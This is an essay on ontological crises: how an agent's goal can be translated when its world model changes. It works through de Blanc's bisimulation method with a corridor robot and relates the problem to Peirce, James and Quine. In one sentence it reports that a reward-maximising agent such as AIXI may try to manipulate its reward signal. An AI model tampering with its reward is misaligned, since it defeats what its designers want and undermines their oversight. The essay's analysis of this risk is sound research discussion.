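# Whether Rival Value Translations That Agree on Every Available Action Differ at All

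## Carrying a goal over to a new model of the world

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal refers to things that its best model of the world no longer contains. The agent then needs a rule for restating the goal in terms of the new model, and more than one rule may fit. If two of these rules lead to the same choice in every situation the agent can now bring about, do they differ at all? The term "ontological crisis" comes from research on artificial agents, but people face a version of the problem too. Philosophers of science have long had a similar argument about rival theories that no experiment can tell apart.

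Decision theorists usually write a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each state the world could be in, with higher numbers for states the agent prefers. The agent estimates how likely each option is to lead to each state, averages the utilities weighted by those probabilities, and picks the option with the highest average. The list of possible states comes from the agent's model of the world. Computer scientists call that set of states and things the agent's ontology, which is the sense used here. Pärnpuu (2016) points out in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* that philosophers use the same word for the study of what reality is like.

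A problem arises when the agent's list of possible states changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that models the world with classical physics and must keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Because temperature depends on how atoms move, the agent's utility function can be defined in terms of their motion. If the agent then switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, let alone fundamental ones, and the new ontology may not include them at all. The utility function is then undefined for the new states. This is different from giving them all a utility of zero, which would make the agent indifferent between them. Without utilities, the agent cannot calculate expected utility.

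The obvious repair is to translate the old goal into a goal over the new states. De Blanc does this with a function φ that maps each new state back to the old state it corresponds to, or to a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state s is then U(φ(s)), the old utility of whatever s maps to. He finds φ by a computer search for the mapping that best lets each model simulate the other. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) later also translates from new to old, defining an ontology translation as a linear map that turns the new model's descriptions into the old model's. The whole difficulty is choosing the map. The utility function alone can't determine it, because it is defined only over the old ontology.

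Sometimes a new model leaves little choice about how to translate a goal. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world but explain them with different hidden variables. They prove that two conditions are needed for the first agent to be sure that its variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever the second agent uses to explain the link between those parts. The two parts must be statistically independent given the value of the first agent's variable, and either part alone must be enough to work out that value. Temperature in a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. One chunk of the gas gives a very precise estimate of the temperature everywhere, and once the temperature is known, the fine detail of one chunk carries almost no information about a distant one. An agent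 that cares about the temperature of a room full of air can therefore expect to find temperature again in a better theory of that air.

But the proof covers only those parts of the world where the two models make the same predictions, and classical and quantum physics make very different predictions about metals. Rival translations could therefore both fit the old goal but assign different values somewhere in the new ontology. De Blanc doesn't take his example this far, but doing so requires only textbook physics. Suppose U1 defines "temperature" as the average kinetic energy of the freely moving particles in the region, as in a classical gas, and U2 defines it as the quantity that two bodies have in common when no heat flows between them. The two definitions agree in a room of air. They differ in a block of copper at room temperature, because the classical formula would convert the average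 kinetic energy of the conduction electrons into more than 30,000 degrees.

If the agent has only a heater and a fan, the same settings are always best under both U1 and U2. But suppose it can also fill the region with copper, which stores nearly three thousand times as much heat per degree as the same volume of air and so holds its temperature far better. Filling the region with copper then scores best under U2 and very badly under U1. U2 uses the right meaning of "temperature" for physics, but the original goal was a function of how particles move, and that wording gives U1 a decent claim to be the correct translation.

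### How people manage

Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) gives a starker version of the problem. A robot collects spare change around its owner's house, using a model that represents the world as ordinary household objects. A prankster upgrades the model to modern particle physics. The robot crashes because its utility function is written for coins with shapes and colours and throws an error when given particles.

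People can learn particle physics without their values breaking down. Dai's explanation is that they never switch fully to the new model. Everyday human models treat the self, other people and inanimate matter as basic items, and human values take those items as their inputs. Pain, for instance, appears in the everyday model as a sort of label attached to a person, and physics has no such label. As far as Dai can tell, people keep the old ontology and the old values and add patches that use physical formulas in limited circumstances. Dai finds this "rather clever". It lets people use physics without deciding exactly which patterns of particle movement are pain or pleasure, or which pattern is oneself.

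Some readers of the post couldn't see a problem. One remarked that learning that apples consist of atoms had never made it any harder to eat them. Another asked for a single serious difficulty in applying morality today, and was given the question of when a foetus becomes able to feel pain, along with a similar question about animals. So the patch already fails in some cases. Dai expects greater difficulties in a future with unfamiliar kinds of mind, where people run as huge numbers of copies or merge into groups without clear boundaries. Someone who wants to give every person's view equal weight needs to know how many people there are, and the old ontology doesn't specify how to count a mind that has just copied itself a thousand times.

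*Ontological Crisis*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site where Dai published, gives a believer's loss of faith as a clear human example. Dai doubts that it counts, or at least that it is severe, because a world of gods, selves, other people and matter is very close to the same world without the gods, and most of a person's goals still refer to things that exist. Dai takes more seriously the possibility that people will find no translation principled enough to satisfy anyone who dislikes moral arbitrariness. A commenter had the opposite worry, writing that plenty of indeterminacy remains if the only requirement is that the change-collecting robot still collect change in its original surroundings.

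### Two translations and one choice

In the general case, an agent has adopted a new ontology and has two translations of its old goal, U1 and U2, which assign different numbers to some of the new states. The agent's option set is everything it can choose at a given time with the abilities it then has. U1 and U2 rank the same option in that set highest. The question is whether anything remains to decide between them.

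Some changes to a utility function are uncontroversially just changes of notation, such as doubling every value of U and adding three. Suppose the heating agent can accept a slightly cool room, worth 0.6, or attempt a repair that is equally likely to leave the room perfect (worth 1) or freezing (worth 0). The cool room has the higher expected value, 0.6 to 0.5. Under 2U + 3 it is still higher, 4.2 to 4. The same holds for every gamble, which decision theorists call a lottery, because the expected value of 2U + 3 is always twice the expected value of U, plus three. Most other changes to the numbers can alter the agent's choices. Squaring them keeps the three outcomes in the same order, but the cool room now scores 0.36 against 0.5 for the repair, so the agent attempts the repair. A rescaled utility function is like a scientific theory whose metric values have been converted into imperial units.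 *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination* (Frost-Arnold and Magnus, 2010) uses that conversion as an example of a pair of theories that are plainly one theory.

The copper example shows that U1 and U2 are not rescalings of each other, so someone who thinks nothing is left to decide needs a stronger principle. This is the decision-relevance criterion, under which a difference between translations matters only if it changes a choice. Its best-known precursor is Charles Sanders Peirce's maxim that the meaning of an idea lies in its conceivable practical effects.

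The case for the criterion is stronger than it may look. A utility function exists to rank options, and two functions that rank the same option first lead to the same choice. There is also no obvious experiment to run, since the agent can learn from observations which state the world is in, but not what that state is worth. Time spent on the question is time not spent heating the room, which is a loss under either translation. Waiting, meanwhile, seems to do no harm. If an option ever turns up on which U1 and U2 disagree, the agent can settle the matter then, when it knows more, and until then everything it does is right under both translations.

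The objection is that new knowledge, tools or resources will give the agent choices it doesn't have today, and the copper may well be among them. A difference that seemed not to matter will then decide what the agent does. Promising to settle the matter later also leaves a gap, because if only choices can give the difference meaning, the agent will reach the first real disagreement knowing no more about how to resolve it than it does now. The disagreement will be resolved anyway, perhaps by whichever translation the agent happened to have.

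Waiting may also have drawbacks, because the agent may have to choose whether to acquire the means of handling copper long before it handles any. U2 gives it a reason to spend resources on those means, and U1 gives it none. To detect such disagreements, one has to compare policies (complete plans for what to do in every situation the agent may meet) rather than single acts. A defender of the criterion can accept all this and reply that the translations did recommend different choices, only earlier than anyone noticed.

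### Agreement now and agreement always

Much of this dispute comes from confusing two kinds of agreement. Two translations agree on present options if they recommend the same choices from the current option set, and they agree on all possible options if they would recommend the same choices whatever abilities the agent came to have. Capability growth is a good objection to anyone who infers from agreement on present options that the translations are the same goal. It has no force against someone who means agreement on all possible options, since by definition no new ability will lead those translations to recommend different choices.

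How strict the second kind of agreement is depends on what counts as "possible". If the agent could come to face a choice between any two lotteries over the new states, the translations would have to rank all lotteries alike. A standard theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern then implies that they differ only by a positive scaling factor and an added constant, which nobody thinks is a real difference. If the agent can never reach some states, the theorem no longer applies, and the case is much harder than the copper one. The translations can agree on all possible options and still give different values to states that no action will ever make more or less likely.

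Philosophers of science have argued over the same gap. When no evidence can separate two theories, one response is to treat them as a single theory in two formulations, which Frost-Arnold and Magnus call the identical rivals response. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argue, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* summarises it, that instruments and background assumptions change, so any verdict that two theories have the same observable consequences holds only relative to the science of the day. Frost-Arnold and Magnus think that neither side has a policy that suits every case, and would consider whether there is evidence that an instrument able to separate the theories is coming. Before the first neutrino detectors, physicists could reasonably expect to detect neutrinos one day, so it would have been rash to treat neutrinos as a manner of speaking.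 But no improvement in existing instruments brings us closer to detecting absolute velocity, so Einstein had good grounds for treating two descriptions that differed only over which body was really moving as the same description. By that standard the copper resembles the neutrino, because the agent has ordinary reasons to expect options that would separate the rival translations.

A new instrument can show that one of two theories is false, but a new option shows only that two translations differ, not which one the agent should follow. In that respect, the problem is closer to a thought experiment by W. V. O. Quine, which Frost-Arnold and Magnus also discuss. Two linguists write manuals for translating an unknown language. Both manuals fit everything the speakers do but give the words different meanings. Quine concluded that there is no hidden fact about which manual is correct.

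### The agent's question and the designer's

So far the question has been what the agent should do, and when U1 and U2 recommend the same heater setting, that question is answered. The agent's designer also wants to know what they have built. Suppose two machines each have a heater and a fan, one runs on U1 and the other on U2, and their logs are identical. The designer would still want to know which machine runs on U1 before anyone gives the machines access to copper, because the two might then act differently.

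An agent can avoid ontological crises altogether if its utility function refers only to its own percepts, because the set of possible input sequences stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about their causes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, works this way and always tries to maximise the values in its reward channel. De Blanc, who writes as a designer throughout, rejects this solution because builders care about changes in the world, the reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate it. He would rather have the programmer state the goal in one comprehensible ontology and have software translate it into all the others before anyone switches the agent on, without waiting to see whether rival translations ever lead to different actions.

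Pärnpuu likewise traces the problem to the designer's intent that the agent keep achieving its original purpose after its model changes. He adds that the designer can't foresee the details during development because the agent may learn things its makers don't know.

Testing helps less than one would hope. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a drone that streams camera and laser-ranging feeds to both an AI and a human overseer. Neither observes the objects directly, but the AI may be much better at guessing their shapes and distances. Variables that the developers can't observe are latent for them, and a training objective can't depend directly on these variables. If U1 and U2 differ only over something latent for the developers, the developers can't directly reward the machine for having one rather than the other.

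## A robot learns that its corridor is longer than it thought

De Blanc tried his method on a world small enough to check by hand. A robot believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move one square left or right, and if it pushes against the wall at either end, it stays where it is. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The goal is to stand at the right end, so that square has a utility of 1 and the other three have 0. The robot then learns that the corridor has five squares.

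Most people would send the robot to the right end of the longer corridor. It is less obvious how a computer could reach that answer from the two models alone, or what it should do with the extra square in the middle, which nobody has given a value. The guarantee Wentworth and Lorell prove doesn't help, because it covers models that make the same predictions. The old model predicts that walking from one end to the other takes three moves, while the new one predicts four.

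### How the method finds a map

The method works on finite state models, which have a limited number of hidden states that the robot can't observe directly. At each time step, the robot issues a motor symbol (here "left" or "right"). The model then enters a state that depends on that symbol and the previous state, and the new state produces a sensor symbol. Both the transition and the sensor symbol can be random. For each action x, a transition matrix Tˣ lists the probabilities of ending up in each state, with one column for each starting state. An output matrix A lists the probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. Two 4-by-4 transition matrices and a 3-by-4 output matrix completely describe the old corridor.

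When the map φ assigns probabilities to several old states for one new state, the new state's utility is the average of theirs, weighted by those probabilities. If φ sends a new square to old square 2 with probability p and to old square 3 with probability 1 − p, the new square has utility pU(2) + (1 − p)U(3).

A good φ should depend only on the structure of the two models, so that relabelling the squares changes nothing. If the models have identical structures, φ should pair each state with its exact counterpart, and if they are nearly identical, φ should come close to doing so. De Blanc expects the models to resemble each other somewhat because both describe the same reality. To measure the resemblance, he adds a second map from old states to new ones, which he writes as φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. He then checks how well each model can simulate the other using the two maps.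 Computer scientists call this two-way simulation bisimulation.

If a robot stands on new square 2 and moves right, the new model predicts that it will arrive at new square 3. To simulate this with the old model, φ first turns new square 2 into old square 2. Moving right in the old model leads to old square 3, and φ⁻¹ turns that back into a new square. The simulation is right as often as φ⁻¹ sends old square 3 to new square 3, so it is always wrong if φ⁻¹ always sends old square 3 to new square 4. The method runs this check for every starting square and every action, then repeats it with the new model simulating the old one. It also checks that the squares it matches produce the same sensor readings.

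De Blanc scores the mismatches with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q, it is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all outcomes. Every move in the corridor has a certain result, so the formula reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability that the simulation gives to what really happens. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 costs nothing, a half costs 0.69, a tenth costs 2.3, and a probability of zero costs infinity. The method looks for the two maps with the lowest total:

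Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The subscript 0 stands for the old model and 1 for the new one, and D adds up the divergences of all the columns. (The formula in the paper has one map too many in each sensor term, so the matrices don't fit together. This version follows the paper's description in words.)

### What ten runs found

De Blanc's program uses hill-climbing. It starts from random maps, makes small changes and keeps those that lower the total. This kind of search can get stuck at a local optimum, where no small change helps even though a better solution exists elsewhere. The program found several local optima, and the paper reports the best of ten runs.

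In that result, the ends of the new corridor map to the ends of the old one, new square 2 maps to old square 2, and new square 4 maps to old square 3. The new middle square maps to old square 2 with probability 0.503 and to old square 3 with probability 0.496.

The near-even split is a compromise between old squares 2 and 3. Mapping the middle square entirely to old square 2 works fairly well for moves to the right. But moving left from old square 2 leads to the left end, while moving left from the real middle square leads only to new square 2. With the φ⁻¹ that the search found, the simulation would give the true outcome a probability of zero, which carries an infinite penalty. Mapping the middle square entirely to old square 3 causes the same problem for moves to the right. The split gives the true outcome a probability of about 0.36 in both directions.

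De Blanc observes that a state translated into the other ontology and back comes out nearly unchanged. This holds well for the two ends. The method does worst on the middle square, the only one with no counterpart in the old model. That square comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276, which is lower than the probability for either neighbour (0.360 and 0.355).

Applying the old utility function after φ gives the right end a utility of 1 and every other square 0, which de Blanc notes is the intuitive answer. Any other split of the middle square would give the same utilities, because old squares 2 and 3 are both worth 0, and p × 0 + (1 − p) × 0 = 0 for any p. The different maps therefore produce exactly the same utility function and agree on all possible options. The decision-relevance criterion gives the right verdict here, since there is only one goal.

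It also means that we learn little from the test about how well the method handles the middle square. The test does check that the method maps the new right end to the old right end, but the sensor readings are enough to determine that match, because each model has exactly one square where the sensor reads "right end".

De Blanc mentions another possible translation, "stretching plausibility a bit": since the corridor is longer than expected, perhaps the robot should stand one step from the right end, on the fourth square from the left, which is also where the old right end was. This translation already leads to different behavior from the first, without the robot needing new abilities. Once at the right end, the robot will keep pushing against the wall under the first translation and step back under the second. It can't stand still on the fourth square, because it can only move left or right,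 so it would have to keep pacing back and forth. The method rejects the second translation with an infinite penalty, because it would match a square that reads "neither" with one that reads "right end".

### A goal that depends on the middle square

The next example, which isn't in de Blanc's paper, keeps his corridor and both models but changes the goal so that the old squares are worth 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1 from left to right. Map A sends the new middle square to old square 2, and map B sends it to old square 3. Both maps otherwise match the one the search found.

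| Value of each new square | 1 | 2 | 3 (middle) | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Map B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| De Blanc's mixed map | 0 | 0.2 | 0.497 | 0.8 | 1 |

The method gives no basis for preferring A to B. The corridor is symmetrical, and swapping left and right turns one map into the other, so their best totals are exactly equal.

Under all three maps, the robot can do no better than walk right, however long it has and however impatient it is. The values never fall from left to right, and a robot that always moves right is always at least as far right as it would be under any other plan. So A and B agree on the robot's present options.

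Suppose someone walls off the right end while the robot is in the middle. The robot can stay or take a door that leads to new square 2 or new square 4 with equal probability. A and B assign the same values to those two squares, so under either map the door is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. Staying is worth 0.2 under A and 0.8 under B, so a robot with map A takes the door and a robot with map B stays. Under the other map, each robot's choice is worth 0.3 less than the alternative.

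Did A and B differ before the wall went up? While the robot was free to walk right, the middle was only somewhere to pass through, and its value had no effect on the best route. But a choice could have brought out the difference earlier. If the robot had expected a 10% chance of being trapped in the middle and someone had offered to install the door in advance, the offer would have been worth 0.03 under A and nothing under B. So the maps recommended different policies all along, at least for a robot that could foresee the wall, and identical walks down the corridor were never enough to show that the two robots had the same goal. (Mathematicians have general results on how changed dynamics expose differences between reward functions, but this case needs only arithmetic.)

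### Averaging the two maps

With de Blanc's mixed map, staying in the middle is worth 0.503 × 0.2 + 0.496 × 0.8, or about 0.497. The robot is nearly indifferent, preferring the door by 0.003.

The robot would be nearly indifferent between staying and taking the door even if old squares 2 and 3 had values other than 0.2 and 0.8. The mixed map treats standing in the middle as a roughly equal chance of being in either of those squares. The door leads with equal chance to new square 2 or 4, which the map sends to the same two old squares. The robot's slight preference for the door is arbitrary, because the mirror image of the mixed map fits equally well and swaps the two probabilities. Under that map, staying is worth about 0.502, so the robot stays.

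Because the new utility is a weighted average of old utilities, using the mixed map amounts to averaging A and B with almost equal weights. An agent unsure which map was correct could do the same. This can give the robot a sensible decision without settling which map is right. If a different door led to new square 4 for certain, then under A taking it would be worth 0.6 more than staying, while under B it would make no difference. The average favours the door by about 0.3, and nobody who accepts either map has a reason to object to taking it.

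It isn't clear why the weights should be equal. The probabilities in φ come from hedging predictions about movement, which has no obvious connection with what the designer wanted. Perhaps the designer gave the two right-hand squares high values because a robot standing there can reach a power socket. Then the value of the middle square depends on the length of the robot's cable, and comparing moves and sensor readings won't reveal that length. At the end of his paper, De Blanc suggests specifying a single model, giving utilities for only some of its states and having the agent generalise to the rest. That would describe the middle square's situation more directly, but the agent would still need a rule for generalising.

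Averaging also requires a common scale. A and B share one because both take their numbers from the same old utility function, but translations produced by unrelated methods might not. Doubling all of B's values changes none of the choices it recommends, but an even average of A and the doubled B makes staying worth 0.9 and the original door 0.75. The average now clearly favors staying, where before it was nearly indifferent, even though only the notation has changed.

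### When the robot gets a new action

So far the options have changed while the maps have stayed the same. That fits de Blanc's plan to translate the goal before anyone switches the agent on. However, the search for φ adds up errors over the robot's available actions, so adding an action can change which map it selects. De Blanc treats the sets of motor and sensor symbols as fixed features of the robot's body and doesn't compare models with different sets. His list of open problems starts with what to do when someone replaces the motors or sensors, and also includes time steps of different sizes and models with continuous states.

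Suppose the robot also had a button that sent it to the left end from anywhere in the left part of the corridor and did nothing elsewhere. The button works on squares 1 and 2 in the old model and on squares 1, 2 and 3 in the new one, so the new middle square behaves like old square 2 when the robot presses it. Only map A predicts this, so map A fits better than map B. The best mixed map also shifts towards old square 2, which lowers the value of the middle square. A mirror-image button that sent the robot to the right end would make map B fit better and raise that value.

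If the robot refits φ each time it acquires a tool, capability growth changes its goal as well as exposing a difference that was already there. A defender of waiting might welcome this, because the robot would know more about how the middle square behaves when it finally had to choose. But the robot's opinion of the middle would depend on which of the two buttons it happened to find, and neither button contains any information about the designer's wishes.

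### Objections to the method

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says he wants to open the subject, not close it. Readers on LessWrong discussed the paper in May 2011, in a thread called *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. One commenter agreed that the problem was important, but thought that choosing and upgrading ontologies raised so many hard philosophical questions that the search for an algorithm was "doomed or at least highly premature". The power socket case gives some support to this view, since a better search wouldn't help with it.

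Another commenter liked the idea of matching structures but couldn't see why the paper measures the match with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The measure isn't symmetric, so swapping the two distributions can change the result. De Blanc specifies the order, treating the models' own matrices as the "true" distributions and the translated ones as the approximations, but he never explains why he uses this measure.

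The robot's near-indifference at the door depends on a choice of measure that the paper doesn't defend. A simpler method would be to count wrong predictions about moves, of which there are 18, ten for the new model and eight for the old one. Let φ⁻¹ send each old end to the matching new end, old square 2 to new square 2, and old square 3 to new square 4. Then maps A and B each get four predictions wrong. Every mixture of the two also gets four wrong on average, so this count gives no reason to choose an even split. The Kullback-Leibler total does favour an even split, because it penalises confident mistakes heavily. Going by the matrices in the paper, the mixed map's total is about 6.9, against about 7.3 for A or B with the best possible φ⁻¹.

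*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* (2024), by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer niplav, gives a later and more technical assessment. It restates the method for Markov decision processes, a standard kind of model in which the agent collects a reward for each state it reaches, and keeps the set of actions the same before and after the change of model. One advantage, according to niplav, is that nobody has to supply the correspondence between old and new states, because the method infers it from how the two models behave. But finite state models are a narrow class, and de Blanc himself says the computation is impractical for large ontologies. The paper also leaves the exact algorithm unclear and contains no formal analysis, so it is hard to tell how much computation the search would need. And if rewards belong to single states and the agent simply adds them up, it can't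 prefer to reach a good state sooner rather than later.

The alternative niplav proposes starts from a correspondence that someone has already supplied. It represents the agent's values as comparisons between pairs of options, recording how strong each preference is, and carries these comparisons over to the new options. The results may be inconsistent, with one option preferred to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. An algorithm called HodgeRank then turns the comparisons into consistent scores.

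The timing of this last step can matter. Niplav gives an example in which an agent changes its ontology twice, and the second change removes an option that all its remaining comparisons depend on. An agent that runs HodgeRank after the first change keeps a slight preference between two of the surviving options, while one that waits until after the second is indifferent between them. The two agents end up with different values even though they went through the same ontology changes and made no choices in between. Niplav conjectures that some other way of resolving the inconsistencies would give the same result whether it was applied early or late, but has no proof.

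## Peirce's diamond that is never scratched

The robot moved down its corridor in the same way under maps A and B, and the difference between them showed only when a wall was built. If nobody had ever built the wall or offered to install a door, would the maps still have been different? Charles Sanders Peirce, the American scientist and philosopher who founded pragmatism, gave opposite answers to a question of this kind in 1878 and 1905, using the example of a diamond that nobody ever scratches.

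### A matter of wording

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce complained that logicians had only two tests of a clear idea, whether you recognise the thing when you meet it and whether you can define it. He added a third. Under his pragmatic maxim, your whole idea of a thing is your idea of those effects that could conceivably have a bearing on practice. The maxim rests on his view that a belief is a habit of action, so two beliefs that lead to the same actions are one belief, just as a tune played in a new key is still the same tune.

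Peirce applied this idea to Holy Communion. Catholics hold that the consecrated wine is literally blood, while Protestants generally hold that it is blood only in a figurative sense, but both expect it to look and taste like wine. Peirce thought it foolish for them to imagine that they disagree if they agree about all its sensible effects, "here and hereafter". Someone who holds the decision-relevance criterion says much the same about two translations that recommend the same choices.

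Peirce says that to call a thing hard is to say that many other substances will not scratch it. He imagines a diamond that forms inside a cushion of soft cotton and stays there until it burns up, and he thinks it would not be false to say that this diamond was soft. One could even say that all hard bodies are soft until something touches them, and that they harden as the pressure rises. That would be a clumsy way to talk, but it wouldn't get any fact wrong. He concludes that, in general, what would happen in circumstances that never arise is a question about how best to arrange the facts, not a question of fact.

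Two imaginary heating machines stand in neighbouring rooms full of air, each with the job of holding its room at a set temperature. One runs on U1, which defines temperature by the energy of moving particles, and the other on U2, which defines it by the flow of heat. A fire destroys both before either encounters copper. By Peirce's 1878 reasoning, whether they had different goals is a matter of wording. He also wrote that hard and soft things don't differ at all "so long as they are not brought to the test". Read literally, that also applies to machines that are still running, so translations that agree on present options would be the same translation, at least for now.

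Other passages in the same essay support the opposite conclusion. Peirce wrote that the identity of a habit depends on how it might lead us to act in any circumstances that could occur, however improbable. By that standard, the machines had different habits from the start. Given the chance, the U2 machine would have filled its room with copper to keep the temperature steady, while the U1 machine would have kept copper out because it would have read the metal as far too hot. Peirce also said that it probably makes no difference whether we call a stone on the dark ocean floor brilliant, but added that someone might fish the stone up tomorrow.

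That last remark makes the early view more cautious but also stranger. If only tests that actually take place count, whether the machines differ in June depends on whether a lorry delivers copper in July, and if the copper never arrives, they never differed.

### The man and the squirrel

People often cite a story by William James, who made pragmatism famous, as a model of how to end an empty dispute. It comes from his 1907 lectures, *Pragmatism*. A squirrel clings to a tree trunk. A man on the far side walks round the tree to see it, but the squirrel moves just as fast and keeps the trunk between them. James's camping party split evenly over whether the man goes round the squirrel, and asked James to decide.

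James replied that the answer depended on what they meant by "round". If they meant passing from the north of the squirrel to the east, south and west, and then to the north again, the man does go round it. If they meant being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it, on its left and in front again, he doesn't, because the squirrel keeps its belly towards him the whole time. Once the campers made that distinction, James saw nothing left to argue about, although one or two of them called his answer an evasion.

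The campers agreed about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment, and would have agreed about any further walk too, so no test remained that could divide them. But nobody ran the scratch test on the diamond, and the dispute is over whether there is a fact about what the result would have been.

James's answer works less well if "round" is part of a goal. Suppose a ranger has orders to walk once round every squirrel he finds. For years he meets only sleeping squirrels, and a single circuit satisfies both senses of the word. Then he meets a lively one. With James's distinction, he can see that his orders have two readings and that a circuit of the tree satisfies only one. But the distinction doesn't settle which reading the orders had, so he could fairly call James's answer an evasion.

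### What Peirce took back

Peirce returned to the diamond in 1905, in a series for *The Monist* that opened with *What Pragmatism Is*. By then he disliked what James and others had made of pragmatism and had renamed his own version "pragmaticism". In the second paper, *Issues of Pragmaticism*, he recalled having said that the hardness of the untested diamond was merely a question of naming, and called the word "merely" an "abominable falsehood". He now argued that to name a thing is to classify it, and a classification can be true or false. The test was whether it would have been wise to do anything whose success depended on the diamond's resisting a scratch. For example, a glazier who needed a cutting tool would have done well to take the diamond out of the cotton and use it.

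In 2014 Phyllis Chiasson suggested on a mailing list for Peirce scholars that this might be just a clearer statement of Peirce's old view, not a change of mind. She dropped the suggestion after Gary Richmond answered with passages from 1905, including one in which Peirce admits that he had gone too far towards nominalism. Nominalism was Peirce's name for any theory that doesn't treat laws and possibilities as real. *Charles Sanders Peirce on Necessity*, by Legg and Misak, quotes a manuscript in which he confesses more bluntly to the "grievous error" of thinking that "what would be could be resolved into what will be".

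The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* explains the change through grammar. The early maxim states what "hard" means in the indicative, as in "if someone rubs this diamond with most materials, it will not scratch." We cannot use such a sentence to decide whether a diamond was hard if it burned before anyone rubbed it. The later maxim uses the subjunctive, as in "if someone were to rub it, it would not scratch," which can be true even if nobody ever rubs it. The new grammar reflected a new view of possibility. Peirce at first called a thing possible if nobody knew it to be false, but from about 1896 he held that some possibilities are real regardless of what anyone knows.

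The later version leads to a different conclusion about the burned machines. U1 and U2 differed if they would have valued some option differently, whether or not that option ever came up. Installing the U1 machine in a copper warehouse would have been a mistake, because it would have treated even cold metal as far too hot. This was true even if nobody ever thought of installing it there.

The range of "some option" depends on the kind of possibility meant. The kinds that Legg and Misak list from Peirce's writings of 1893 include practical possibility, which depends on what resources people have, and physical possibility, which depends only on the laws of nature. For a machine with a heater and a fan, filling the room with copper is physically possible but practically impossible. Translations that agree on all present options agree on what is practically possible today, but to agree on all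 possible options they must also agree on anything the agent could ever acquire the means to do, which may include everything physically possible.

Peirce did set a limit in 1905, when he wrote that a possibility which could never become actual, in the sense of bearing on conduct, would be nothing at all. This is one of 61 formulations of his maxim collected in Schmidt's *Peirce's Maxim of Pragmatism* (2020). So the older Peirce still sided with the decision-relevance criterion when two translations agree on all possible options. He gave up only the step from "no choice has shown a difference" to "there is no difference".

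Schmidt also argues that for Peirce the full meaning of a concept is advice to the person using it: if you want this result in these conditions, do that. Readers usually take "hard" as a forecast of how the diamond behaves when somebody scratches it, and Schmidt thinks they are looking for the practical effects in the wrong place, although the advice is sound only if the forecast is true. For the machines, this means that the choices of the person installing them matter too. "This one runs on U1" is advice to whoever decides where to install the machine, who may need it long before the machine has anything new to choose.

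### Which version the criterion needs

Anyone who ignores the difference between U1 and U2 because they agree today has to accept Peirce's 1878 view. Peirce himself abandoned that view, and it has the awkward consequence that the machines' present goals depend on next month's deliveries. It also leaves the designer with nothing to ask about U1 and U2 before handing over the copper.

The 1905 version is much easier to defend, but under it the copper case counts against the view that the translations don't differ. A defender of that view can still say the difference isn't worth settling yet. Whether that's right depends on how likely copper is, how much a wrong choice would lose, and whether the question will be easier to answer later. It may well be true of a particular machine, but it has to be argued for each one, and a theory of meaning can't establish it.

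The later version also depends heavily on the word "would", so it has to explain what makes it true that an agent would choose one thing over another when it has never faced the choice. The diamond's structure provides a good explanation in its case. Strong bonds lock its carbon atoms together in every direction, as they did inside the cotton, and other diamonds with that structure have resisted scratching many times. A machine with U1 stored in its memory also has a structure that can be checked. An engineer can read the function and work out what it recommends about copper, or run a copy of the machine in a simulation and see what it chooses.

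The case is different for an agent that hasn't translated its goal yet. An hour before the heating machine learns quantum physics, nothing in it refers to conduction electrons, and what it would do with copper depends on the translation it is about to adopt. Chance may decide which one that is, because De Blanc's search starts from random maps, and maps A and B score exactly the same. "If this robot had updated its model and then been trapped in the middle, it would have taken the door" is then like "if I had tossed this coin, it would have landed heads". David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker each wrote a standard theory of such sentences. Lewis counted the coin sentence false, along with the matching sentence about tails, while Stalnaker thought neither sentence is true or false. On both accounts, A and B differ, but the robot had neither of them before the update.

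A true statement about what something would do can mislead us about what it is like now. In *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994), the philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device that makes it live the instant a conductor touches it. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, even though the wire is dead. The robot that refits its map whenever it finds a new button is similar. It may be true that it would take the door if it had the button, but finding the button is what gives it that preference. To avoid this problem, we have to ask what the robot would choose if it kept its present goal. That assumes we can already say what its present goal is, which is what we were using the test to find out.

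### Quine's two manuals

In the cases so far, a new option could always, in principle, reveal a difference. Quine's argument about rival translation manuals is harder to answer because it isn't limited to what people have already said. In *Word and Object* (1960) he imagines a linguist among people whose language has no known relatives and no interpreters. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that it means "rabbit" and checks by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions, noting when people agree.

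Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached parts of a rabbit, so pointing at one means pointing at the other. The linguist could point first at an ear and then at a foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the question needs a word for "the same", which another linguist can translate as "part of the same rabbit as". The answer "yes" then fits both manuals. Quine argued that the second linguist can always make up for the odd translation of "gavagai" by adjusting enough other words. The two manuals will fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still conflict, so he thought that no fact makes one of them right.

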